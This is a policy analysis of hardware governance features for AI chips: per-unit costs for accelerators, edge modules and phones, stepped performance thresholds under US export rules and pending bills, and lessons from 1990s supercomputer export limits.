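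The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared such checks with physical inspections in a September 2026 study. Infobae reports that the study found the signal-based method the cheapest option. The summary in CSET's *Export Controls* instead calls it more cost-effective than inspections, and recommends adding a small number of inspections. The summary gives no dollar figure for either method.

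CSET's ranking should hold even more strongly for edge devices. If an inspection costs $5,000, checking 10,000 GPUs in one building costs 50 cents per GPU, while checking 10,000 modules, each in a different delivery van, could cost $5,000 per module. But CSET's combination, like the one IAPS suggests, requires some inspections, and a single inspection could cost more than a $250 module.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million over 2026–2031, mainly for ten extra staff at BIS. It puts private costs below $214 million a year, but this covers only the information that companies without a licence requirement must provide. Conditions attached to an export licence do not count as a mandate under the law that governs these estimates, so the figure gives little indication of what the mechanisms themselves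 would cost. Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to analyse that cost in a report.

### A $50 feature on different chips

A feature that costs $50 per unit adds about 0.2% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator, about 1.7% to that of a $3,000 robot computer, and 20% to that of a $250 edge module.

| Cost of the feature | $30,000 accelerator | $3,000 robot computer | $250 edge module |
|---|---|---|---|
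| $2 | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| $10 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 4% |
| $50 | 0.17% | 1.7% | 20% |
| $300 | 1% | 10% | 120% |

Aarne and Petrie use overheads of 5% and 10% as illustrations, not measurements, to argue that the scheme could remain affordable even if security components were duplicated so that rival countries could each supply one. These percentages can't simply be applied to cheaper products. Five per cent of a $30,000 accelerator is $1,500, enough to buy six of the edge modules.

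Sales volume matters as much as price, because the maker has to recover the one-time costs:

Cost per unit = hardware + running cost over the device's life + (one-time cost ÷ units sold)

Suppose a hardware feature costs $10 million to design and certify, $5 per unit to build and $1 per unit per year to run. A software check costs $1 million to set up and 20 cents per unit per year. The accelerator and the phone processor last five years, and the edge modules last ten.

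| Product | Price | Units sold | Hardware feature | Software check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $30,000 | 500,000 | $30 (0.1%) | $3 (0.01%) |
| Edge module, large maker | $250 | 1 million | $25 (10%) | $3 (1.2%) |
| Edge module, small maker | $250 | 20,000 | $515 (206%) | $52 (21%) |
| Phone processor | $50 | 50 million | $10 (20%) | $1 (2%) |

The small maker couldn't sell its module with the hardware feature, and even the software check would be a burden. If the one-time cost of the hardware feature fell to $1 million, the small maker would still pay $65 per unit, or 26% of the price. The phone company, by contrast, can spread the design cost over so many processors that only the unit and running costs matter.

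Shared designs would help small chipmakers. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source security projects, as models for an internationally trusted design. They prefer that approach to copying existing commercial modules, which makers often integrate tightly with their own processors and usually build to withstand less determined attackers. A small company that adopted an open design would still have to fit it into its chip and pay for certification.

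### Security hardware in phones and edge chips

Phones and many edge chips already have three useful functions. Secure boot checks the digital signature on each piece of start-up software before running it. A protected key store, such as the one in Apple's Secure Enclave, signs messages with a secret key that ordinary software cannot read. A trusted execution environment, such as Arm's TrustZone, isolates sensitive programs from the main operating system. Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and cameras, also have secure boot and trusted execution.

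The maker of a chip with all three may be able to add attestation without new silicon. That would bring the cost closer to those in the table's software column. The maker would still have to write the software, register the keys and run the servers.

These functions mainly protect the owner from thieves and hostile software, but a governance feature has to withstand the owner, who can take the device apart and spend months attacking it. In 2018, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console and the Jetson TX1. The flaw let owners bypass secure boot with a USB cable. Nvidia couldn't fix the chips it had already sold because the code was in read-only memory. Nintendo had sold more than 17 million consoles by then.

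An owner may also be able to extract the chip's key, so Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify each GPU by small physical differences instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so it is unclear how well it would work among millions of similar phones.

Even a perfectly protected key proves only which chip replied, so the chip's distance has to be estimated from how long the reply takes. A data-centre chip on a fast wired connection can answer a nearby server in about a millisecond, which places it within 150 kilometres. A phone on a mobile network might take 40 milliseconds, which places it only within 6,000 kilometres. If the server were in Singapore, the phone could be in Singapore, Shenzhen or Tokyo. Satellite positioning is more precise, but a cheap radio transmitter can imitate the satellites'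 signals, and the owner controls what reaches the antenna.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This could work for robots on a factory floor, but it suits phones poorly because the devices around them change throughout the day.

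### Devices that move, go offline and change owners

Edge devices often lose their connection for innocent reasons. A drone may spend months in a cupboard, and a mining robot may work underground. If 10 million devices had to report and 1% were offline, officials would have 100,000 cases to investigate. The ten staff in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate work about 20,000 hours a year in total, so a single round of checks would take them the whole year at 12 minutes per case. Ignoring short disconnections would reduce the workload but give a smuggler more time before anyone investigated.

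Cars and factory machines often last 10 to 20 years. Someone would have to run the governance features' servers, renew their certificates and fix their security flaws for that long, perhaps after the chipmaker had closed. Operating licences would be especially risky, because machines in good condition could stop running if the licence server were abandoned.

Tracking resales would be another burden if the rules covered phones. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user, and require companies in the supply chain to provide the information. For a data-centre chip, the record would usually list a company and a building. Roughly 200 million used phones are sold each year, so a similar register for phones would have to record about that many changes of owner annually. New phones would add 1.2 billion entries a year, compared with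 about 5 million for the tracked data-centre chips.

A phone register would also record where private individuals live and travel. The amendment would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders, and to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms. Those provisions concern products made for data centres, and a phone rule would need much stricter ones. Recording only each phone's country would reveal less but make inspections harder to arrange.

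Opponents of the bill argue that mandatory features could introduce security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares them with the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages. A researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it. The comparison fits an operating licence better than a location check, because a licence gives an outsider power over the device, while a location check needs no access to the owner's data.

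The Center for AI Safety replies that a software location check would create no new hardware vulnerabilities, because it would use attestation functions already in modern GPUs. That may be true, but software has its own flaws. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs whose monitoring data was openly available online, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Operators had left Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a common monitoring tool, exposed to the internet. Lava also found a flaw that let an outsider crash the monitoring, which Nvidia fixed in an update. DCGM Exporter is not a governance feature, but a location service would face similar problems, and most owners of phones and cameras have no administrator to install fixes.

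### Edge chips near a TPP of 4,800

The fastest edge products are close to the main 3A090 threshold of 4,800 TPP. Nvidia rates Jetson Thor, its 2025 computer for robots, at 2,070 teraflops in FP4 with sparsity, or 1,035 without. Its TPP is therefore 1,035 × 4 = 4,140, and a successor 16% faster would exceed the threshold.

| Nvidia module | Year | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
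| Jetson AGX Xavier | 2018 | 256 | 137 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 2022 | 1,100 | 205 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 2024 | 268 | 102 |
| Jetson Thor | 2025 | 4,140 | 273 |

TPP roughly quadrupled with each generation of the top module, so the next one could easily pass 4,800. In the $250 class, the Orin Nano Super would have to become 18 times faster to reach that level. A recent iPhone, at about 280, would need a similar speedup.

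Whether 3A090 covers Jetson Thor already depends more on its intended market than on how far its TPP of 4,140 falls below 4,800. If Nvidia designed or marketed the same product for data centres, 3A090's density tests would cover it unless it had more than about 2,590 square millimetres of applicable silicon (4,140 ÷ 1.6), three times the largest die that current machines can print. 3A090 would cover a successor that reached 4,800 whatever its market. The Chip Security Act would still exclude that successor as a product for robots, but a feature rule that used TPP alone would not.

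Buyers could in theory combine these modules into a cluster. Four Jetson Thors have slightly more TPP than an H200 and cost about $12,000 at the launch volume price of $2,999 each, less than half the price of an H200. But each module has only 6% of the H200's memory bandwidth, and its network links carry about 25 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H200. Jetson Thor is therefore a poor choice for large training runs, though a buyer could still run many separate inference jobs on a collection of modules.

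Cost would be a minor obstacle to a light feature at this level. Even the $50 feature would add less than 2% to the price of a Jetson Thor. The practical problems remain, since the robot may work offline and stay in service for a decade. But its owner is usually a business, and there are far fewer of these robots than phones.

### Would buyers switch to foreign chips?

If governance features make US chips more expensive or less trusted, buyers may choose foreign chips that a US rule doesn't cover. DQIndia's opinion article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that mandatory tracking would suggest growing US government control and raise doubts about the security and privacy of US technology. It accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track their own chips, but objects to a mandate.

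The effect of a higher price alone depends heavily on the product. Suppose a maker loses 2% of its sales for every 1% it adds to the price. A feature that added $50 to the price would reduce its accelerator sales by about 0.3% but its sales of $250 modules by 40%. Buyers of cheap edge modules also have more alternatives. China's Rockchip, for example, makes processors for inexpensive boards that can run small vision models. A customer who needs only that has little reason to pay extra for a faster US chip. Switching is harder for companies that have written their software for Nvidia's tools.

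Evidence that distrust alone drives buyers away is mixed. For example, Chinese officials warned about the H20 and it sold weakly in China, but Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry. Those sales therefore don't show how a buyer in Brazil or Germany would react to a location check.

Commercial satellites are a better example of buyers avoiding a US rule. In 1999 the United States moved them to its munitions list, which made exports much harder. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, later sold satellites to China that it advertised as free of US-controlled parts. That rule restricted the sale itself, a much heavier burden than a $3 software check, so the case is better evidence that buyers will avoid strict requirements than that they will avoid cheap ones.

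Governance features could also attract buyers if they brought easier access to chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed this for an exception that let each foreign firm import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The proposal would have cut the limit to 200 for ordinary chips but kept up to 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate, so a firm that accepted the features could have bought 8.5 times as many without a licence. The government has since withdrawn the rule that contained the exception, so nobody knows whether buyers would have taken the offer. A similar offer would have little appeal for cheap edge modules, which customers can already buy without a licence.

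The burden on chipmakers also depends on whose products the rule covers. A requirement on US exports puts US makers at a disadvantage in every foreign market. If a country instead required the feature on every chip sold there, a Rockchip board would face the same duty as a Jetson. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes this approach to general product security. Its duties are due to apply from December 2027 to most connected products sold in the EU, wherever they come from. Large companies would still find such a rule easier to meet than small ones.

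Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to assess each year how well foreign chips compete with US ones. That would provide better evidence than exists now, but only for products the Act covers. If the United States later extended the requirements to edge modules, Commerce would have to measure that market separately, preferably starting before the change, so it could tell whether the requirements had caused buyers to switch.

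## Should requirements increase in steps with chip performance?

A location check might cost a few dollars per chip and a tamper-resistant enclosure more than a thousand, so there is little reason for one cutoff to trigger both. Under a stepped scheme, owners would register chips above a low cutoff, chips above a higher cutoff would also need location verification, and only the fastest chips would need strong tamper-resistant controls. US export rules already treat chips in steps, but those steps determine how hard it is to sell a chip to China, not what the chip must contain.

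### An illustrative scheme

The numbers in this scheme come from existing rules and bills. It applies only to data-centre products, and each step adds requirements to those of the step below.

| Step | Chips it applies to | Added duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TPP of 1,600 or more | Registration: the maker records the serial number and first buyer, and owners report moves and resales |
| 2 | TPP of 4,800 or more, or step 1 chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s | Location verification |
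| 3 | TPP of 21,000 or more | Usage reporting from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure |

Five real chips would fall into these steps:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Highest step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 900 | 1 | Low on both measures |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 2 | Memory bandwidth |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 2 | TPP |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | 2 | TPP, but only 0.4% below step 3 |
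| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 3 | TPP |

Most V100s are already in data centres, so their owners, not Nvidia, would have to register them. The H20 moves up a step because of its memory, which is consistent with the argument for location checks on inference chips. The MI325X is subject to the same requirements as the H200, although it has 32% more TPP.

Suppose registration costs $1 per chip, a location check $10 and an enclosure $1,000. Applied to the roughly 20 million chips that Epoch AI tracked from 2022 to late 2025, the scheme compares with two single cutoffs as follows:

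| Rule | Total cost | Share of TPP in enclosures | Share of TPP with location checks | Share of TPP with no duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | $2.85 billion | 43% | 96% | 0% |
| All duties at 21,000 | $2.70 billion | 43% | 43% | 57% |
| All duties at 4,800 | $14.6 billion | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The steps cost about $150 million more than a single line at 21,000, but they let the government learn where most of the remaining compute is. The line at 4,800 gives much stronger protection at five times the cost. These unit costs are invented, but the result holds as long as the enclosure costs far more than the other two features. The enclosure is still a design, so only the first two steps could operate for at least two years.

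### Registration at a low line

Aarne and Petrie favour a low-cost register of data-centre chips because it would make closer oversight easier later. Suppose a government first requires location checks at a TPP of 15,000, then decides in 2030 to lower the threshold to 4,800. In Epoch's data to late 2025, about 6.6 million chips fall between those two thresholds. A register would give officials a list of serial numbers and owners to start from. Otherwise, they would need a census of chips that companies had bought, resold and moved over several years, and owners with something to hide would be the least likely to respond.

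A register contains only what people report. A shell company could register 1,000 chips at a warehouse in Malaysia, ship them to China and dissolve, and the entry would look the same as an honest one until an inspector visited. Random visits would catch some of these cases. The register would also be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, because it would show where a country keeps its computing power.

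Most of the benefit of a very low line comes from older chips, because few new data-centre chips score below 4,800.

### The steps in current export rules

A company needs a licence to send a data-centre chip in 3A090's upper group, such as the H200, to China. It can send one in the lower group, such as the A30, under the 25-day notice procedure instead, unless BIS objects.

Nvidia's response to the lower step suggests that a light duty with an unpredictable outcome can deter a company almost as much as a heavy one. Nvidia could have doubled the H20's TPP to just under 4,800 and stayed in the lower group, but it kept the chip below both groups. At the higher TPP, the same 814-square-millimetre die would have had a performance density of 5.90, just under the 5.92 at which the upper group starts. Nvidia apparently gave up half the possible speed to avoid a 25-day notice, probably because BIS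 could have responded by demanding a licence, though it may have had other reasons too.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a much higher step. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It gave the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X only just qualifies, so officials probably chose the limits with existing products in mind. The presumption of refusal still applies to chips that reach either limit and to any chip shipped to China from a third country.

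To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- the sales will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers;
- the total TPP of that product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- the chips are not for military users, and the buyer screens anyone who will use them remotely;
- a cloud provider that uses the chips will not pass on models trained on them to undisclosed customers without permission;
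- an independent laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in any party to the sale. It must do the testing on US territory, so chips made in Taiwan must be shipped there first. It checks that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than the application claims. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends case-by-case review for the exporters that use it until they find another.

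The rule does not set a minimum number of chips that the laboratory must test from each batch. If 5% of the chips in a batch were faster than declared, testing 20 chips would give a 64% chance of finding at least one of them, and testing 59 would give a 95% chance. A scheme that required more features at each performance cutoff could use the same kind of test at every cutoff. But a speed test does not show whether a buyer could later remove a firmware limit, so the laboratory would also have to examine how the maker had slowed the chip.

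None of the January conditions requires a governance feature. BIS may check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but promises about remote users and transferred models are hard to verify from documents. A usage report could provide some independent evidence.

Little is known about how the step works in practice. Lau and colleagues report that, as of 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

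### Covered and restricted chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would replace the presumption of denial in the January policy's upper step with a ban. The April 2026 U.S. Senate text defines two classes of data-centre chip. One class, "covered" chips, includes any chip that falls under 3A090 or its companion entry for computers, closely resembles a product that does, or reaches any of the bandwidth limits that would cover the H20. The definition also includes 3A090's lowest TPP and density thresholds for data-centre chips, so they would still apply even if BIS raised its own.

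A "restricted" chip is a covered chip with a TPP of at least 21,000, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. Lower thresholds apply to products first marketed after 1 January 2026. The H200 and MI325X would be covered but not restricted, while the B200 would be restricted. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, also describes Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips as restricted.

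Commerce would have to refuse every licence to sell a restricted chip to China or another country of concern. It could license the sale of a covered chip, but only if it sent Congress the application at least 30 days beforehand. It would also have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" kept the buyer from supporting that country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale would not reduce the US lead in total installed processing capacity. A location check or usage report might help to meet the condition on the buyer, though the bill names neither.

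The bill would replace 3A090's two groups with one class and apparently end the notice procedure for lower-group data-centre chips. The distinction between covered and restricted chips would also make no practical difference to Chinese buyers at first, because Commerce would have to refuse both until 14 days after it sent Congress the required AI strategy. The April text sets no deadline for that strategy.

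Congress has since revised the bill several times. Representative Brian Mast's June 2026 amendment to the House defence bill has the same classes and thresholds but would also stop a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described an earlier version as letting Congress ban H200 and MI325X sales that the administration had allowed. Blocking sales this way would be difficult because a joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

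The Act entered the Senate's defence bill in July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists provisions that appear to differ from the April text in two ways. The ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months, whereas the April text had no end date. The certifications for less advanced chips are also closer to the January conditions, covering US supply, factory capacity, existing limits on users and unauthorised remote access. The list does not mention the US lead in processing capacity, but a press release may omit details.

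Reports differ on how long the ban would last in the version now in the final defence package. Lau and colleagues say it would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. Eastland also reports limits on remote access but describes a ban of at least 18 months. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but Commerce can change the thresholds after 18 months, much as the April text allowed after a longer wait. The 21,000 threshold also remains unconfirmed until Congress releases the text.

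### Lighter export rules for chips with features

A government can also relax its export rules for chips that carry governance features. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed two features that could exempt chips otherwise covered by 3A090. One was an operating licence. The other, called a "fixed set", would let each chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of other chips. A buyer could then run models on the chips but not join thousands of them into a training cluster.

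This gives chipmakers a reason to build features instead of designing around them. It also lets the government match the concession to the feature. A fixed set reduces what a buyer can do with the chip, so it could justify a sale that would otherwise be too risky. A location check only detects that a chip has moved after the fact, when the government may have no way to recover it.

The Chip Security Act goes less far because its reporting clause only has Commerce recommend looser rules, so a chipmaker deciding what to build today can't count on getting them. The "High Security" certificate described earlier offered a clearer benefit, a higher licence-free limit.

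Current rules and bills mostly base exemptions on who owns the chips rather than on what features the chips have. The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would exempt "trusted United States persons" from licences for chips they operate in most countries. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, undergo annual audits or attestations, and keep at least half of its covered processing capacity in the United States. According to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*, the November 2026 rule on remote access added licence requirements for some shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempted qualifying companies with US headquarters. A Malaysian company would get no comparable exemption, even if it installed location checks on every chip.

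### Designing under each step

Three cutoffs give chipmakers more thresholds to design just below, but crossing each one adds less cost than crossing a single cutoff for all three duties. Suppose a chip sells for $10,000 and its price is proportional to its speed. If all three duties began at a TPP of 4,800, they would add $1,011, and slowing the chip to avoid them would be cheaper than complying for TPPs up to about 5,340, a range that includes the A100. In the stepped scheme, crossing 4,800 adds only the $10 location check, so slowing the chip would be cheaper only up to about 4,805.

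The largest increase in cost comes at 21,000, where the enclosure adds $1,000. For a $25,000 chip, it would make financial sense to reduce performance to just below 21,000 if the chip would otherwise score up to about 21,900. None of the chips in Epoch's data scores between 21,000 and 36,900, so this would affect future products more than present ones. Some customers might also pay extra to avoid usage reports, which would make it worthwhile to slow chips with somewhat higher scores. But a maker who slowed a chip to 20,999 would still have to provide location verification and registration, whereas a single cutoff at 21,000 would exempt the same chip from all requirements.

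Buyers can also combine chips from a lower step. A cluster of 100,000 MI325Xs would have as much TPP as 132,000 H200s, but in the illustrative scheme it would need no usage reporting.

The January policy has the same weakness. Its speed limit applies to each chip, so only the 50% cap restricts the total. Lawfare estimates that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which is enough for about nine clusters of 100,000 and roughly twice the expected 2026 output of China's own chip factories. The cap is also calculated separately for each product, so a second chip that sold well in the United States would add its own allowance.

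Registration helps with this problem because officials can add up the chips at each site. A scheme could impose extra duties once a site exceeded 12 million TPP, the BIS threshold for rented computing, which 574 MI325Xs would reach. Enclosures are hard to add to chips already in use, so those duties would have to be inspections or software reports.

### Complexity and the case for one line

The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains 11 numerical tests, three of which repeat others for newer chips. A product's status also depends on its launch date, its intended market and its similarity to other products. Nvidia can employ specialists to work this out once per product, but it is harder for a reseller, or for a data centre that owns four generations of chips with different requirements. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that this bill,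 the Chip Security Act and a third bill on chipmaking equipment would together create enough cost and uncertainty to drive some customers away from US technology. He objects to the bills' combined burden rather than to steps in particular, but each additional class of chip adds some of that uncertainty.

A single cutoff is better when the government wants only one feature, or several that cost about the same. A location check that costs $10 on an H200 costs about $10 on a B200, so putting the two chips in separate classes would achieve nothing. A single cutoff is also better while the stronger feature is unavailable. If a law reserved a top step for enclosures that nobody could buy yet, chipmakers could design chips to fall just below that step years before it protected anything.

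Fewer cutoffs would also suit an international agreement, because governments would have to negotiate each one and inspectors from rival countries would have to agree on whether a chip exceeds it. Two cutoffs might be a reasonable compromise, with a low one for registration and a high one for all other requirements. A dispute about the low cutoff would then be about registering a chip, which is much easier to concede than putting an enclosure around it.

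## Should the cutoff be fixed or rise as hardware improves?

The main threshold in 3A090, a TPP of 4,800, was 30% of the TPP of Nvidia's fastest chip when BIS adopted it in October 2023. It is now about 3% of the fastest chip's TPP. A fixed cutoff for governance features will cover more kinds of product every year, while one that rises with hardware will no longer cover some chips that officials once thought powerful enough to monitor. The US government faced the same problem with its limits on supercomputer exports from 1991 to 2006. It raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold before replacing the metric it was based on.

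### How far 4,800 has fallen behind

| Nvidia data-centre chip | Year | TPP | 4,800 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 96% |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 30% |
| B200 | 2024 | 40,000 | 12% |
| B300 | 2025 | 60,000 | 8% |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 3% |

Nvidia rates the B200 slightly lower in some servers, which gives a TPP of 36,000 and a share of 13%. The Rubin score uses the 35,000 FP4 teraflops that Nvidia announced for training. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 for inference, which would give a TPP of 200,000 if regulators accepted it as a dense speed.

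The top score grew 28-fold in six years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the best chip will score about 1.2 million in 2030, and a cutoff of 4,800 will be 0.4% of that. Some of the past growth came from shorter number formats and may not continue. But even if the top score grew only 1.4-fold a year, it would pass 500,000 by 2030.

As hardware improves, a fixed cutoff of 4,800 TPP would bring in little more data-centre capacity, since chips below it made up only 1% of the TPP shipped in 2025. It would have a larger effect on other products. Nvidia's top gaming cards have improved by about 28% a year. If the rest of the range keeps the same pace, the successor to the RTX 5080 will pass 4,800, and a mid-range successor to the RTX 4060 will do so around 2030. A $250 edge module would reach 4,800 in the early 2030s and a phone later that decade. A fixed cutoff that applied to every market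 would reach ordinary gaming PCs within about four years, but one with a data-centre condition like the one in both bills would add few products.

### Five rules, run forward

A fixed cutoff is the simplest rule. Under scheduled review, officials reset the cutoff at set intervals. An indexed cutoff moves by formula, based on a share of the best chip's score or a percentile of shipped compute, such as the level that covers 80% of the TPP sold. The formula could also account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of model performance. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI and their co-authors estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

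The table assumes a best chip of 140,000 in 2026, growth by a factor of 1.7 a year and a halving every eight months. It also assumes that the reviewers meet every two years and set the cutoff at 30% of the previous year's best chip.

| Rule | Line in 2026 | Line in 2028 | Line in 2030 | 2030 line as a share of the best chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0.4% |
| Reviewed every two years | 18,000 | 71,000 | 206,000 | 18% |
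| 30% of the best chip | 42,000 | 121,000 | 351,000 | 30% |
| Covers 80% of shipped TPP | 34,000 | 99,000 | 286,000 | 24% |
| Falls with algorithmic efficiency | 4,800 | 600 | 75 | 0.006% |

A cutoff reset at each review would fall from 18% of the best chip's performance to about 6% just before the next reset. That variation is tolerable if the reviews happen on time.

A cutoff set as a share of the best chip's performance depends heavily on what counts as the best chip. When the B300 replaced the B200 at the top, a 30% rule would have raised the cutoff from 12,000 to 18,000 TPP because of a faster 4-bit mode, although the 8-bit speed hadn't changed. The H100 and H200 would have fallen below the cutoff, along with nearly a quarter of all the TPP shipped since 2022. Cerebras claims 125,000 teraflops for its WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate. If that were accepted as a dense 16-bit speed,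 the chip's TPP would be 2 million and the cutoff 600,000, which no Nvidia chip reaches. Counting only chips that sell more than, say, 100,000 units a year would exclude the WSE-3 but wouldn't prevent jumps like the one caused by the B300.

A percentile cutoff depends on sales figures that chipmakers rarely publish. In Epoch AI's data to late 2025, the 80% rule sets the cutoff at 14,688, the score of Google's TPU v6e. With Epoch's earlier estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, chips at or above that score would have held only 79%, so the cutoff would have fallen to about 12,200, the score of Huawei's Ascend 910C. A regulator could demand confidential sales figures from US companies, but not from Huawei. The projection also assumes that the spread between fast and slow chips stays the same.

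The efficiency formula is the least workable. By 2030 its cutoff would be below the score of an average phone. The uncertainty is just as serious, because the 2030 cutoff would be about 450 with a halving time of 14 months, but 6 with a halving time of 5 months. Nobody could design a product around a legal cutoff that depended on such an estimate.

A rising cutoff also needs a rule for chip models that later fall below it. Under the 30% rule, Rubin would fall below the cutoff in late 2028, when Nvidia might still be selling it and most existing units would have years of use left. Regulators could keep covering such models, which would cost the maker little because the feature would already be in the design.

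### The supercomputer limits, 1991 to 2006

The United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer exports, and for seven years they controlled a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. Like TPP, MTOPS measured theoretical peak performance, adjusted for the length of the numbers involved.

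McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the later increases:

| Date adopted or announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
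| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The first two figures defined a supercomputer. Those from 1996 are licence thresholds for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Until August 2000 they applied only to civilian buyers in those countries, and military buyers faced lower thresholds.

The government could hardly have kept the original threshold. By the early 1990s, it was regulating makers of workstations (powerful desk-side computers) as supercomputer companies. By 2004, most new desktop computers reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1991 threshold.

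The timing was poor, though. The threshold for civilian buyers stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half. Goodman and colleagues had already complained in 1995 that officials put off reviews until industry pressure built up, and recommended a review at least every twelve months.

Congress slowed the process in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only six months after sending Congress a written justification. The justification had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on US security.

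The waiting period applied to increases in the notification level but not in the licence threshold. In August 2000 the licence threshold rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. Between those dates, the exporter of a 20,000-MTOPS machine had to give notice but needed a licence only if an agency objected.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (GAO, 2000), it objected mainly that the controls applied to single machines, when people had already linked readily available computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the licence threshold. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that such clusters were harder to run than to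 build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would automate.

The 2002 increase had a different weakness, which was that officials relied on what the industry told them. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a report that the new Intel Itanium processor prompted the increase, since a popular server design with 32 of them would score about 190,000. The administration told Congress that ten named companies would make such servers widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 2002) and found that only Unisys was producing one. Commerce disputed the criticism, and the State Department answered that clustering had already made control impossible. But an October 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that clusters could not match stand-alone machines, so the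 government had not settled the question its policy depended on.

In February 2006 the President replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance and set the new threshold at 0.75 "weighted teraflops". The new measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no record of how officials had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives. Of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 could go to countries such as China without a licence under the new threshold. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical and that computers became obsolete in three to six years. GAO answered that a machine too old for the US government could still have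 military value elsewhere.

The history supports letting the cutoff move, but it also shows how easily officials with discretion can raise it to fit the next product. The January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 for sales to China, just above AMD's MI325X, looks like a recent example. A published formula would at least make such a choice harder to hide. The 1997 law required good reasons for increases but let them take effect even if the reasons were poor, so a review needs some consequence if officials skip the analysis.

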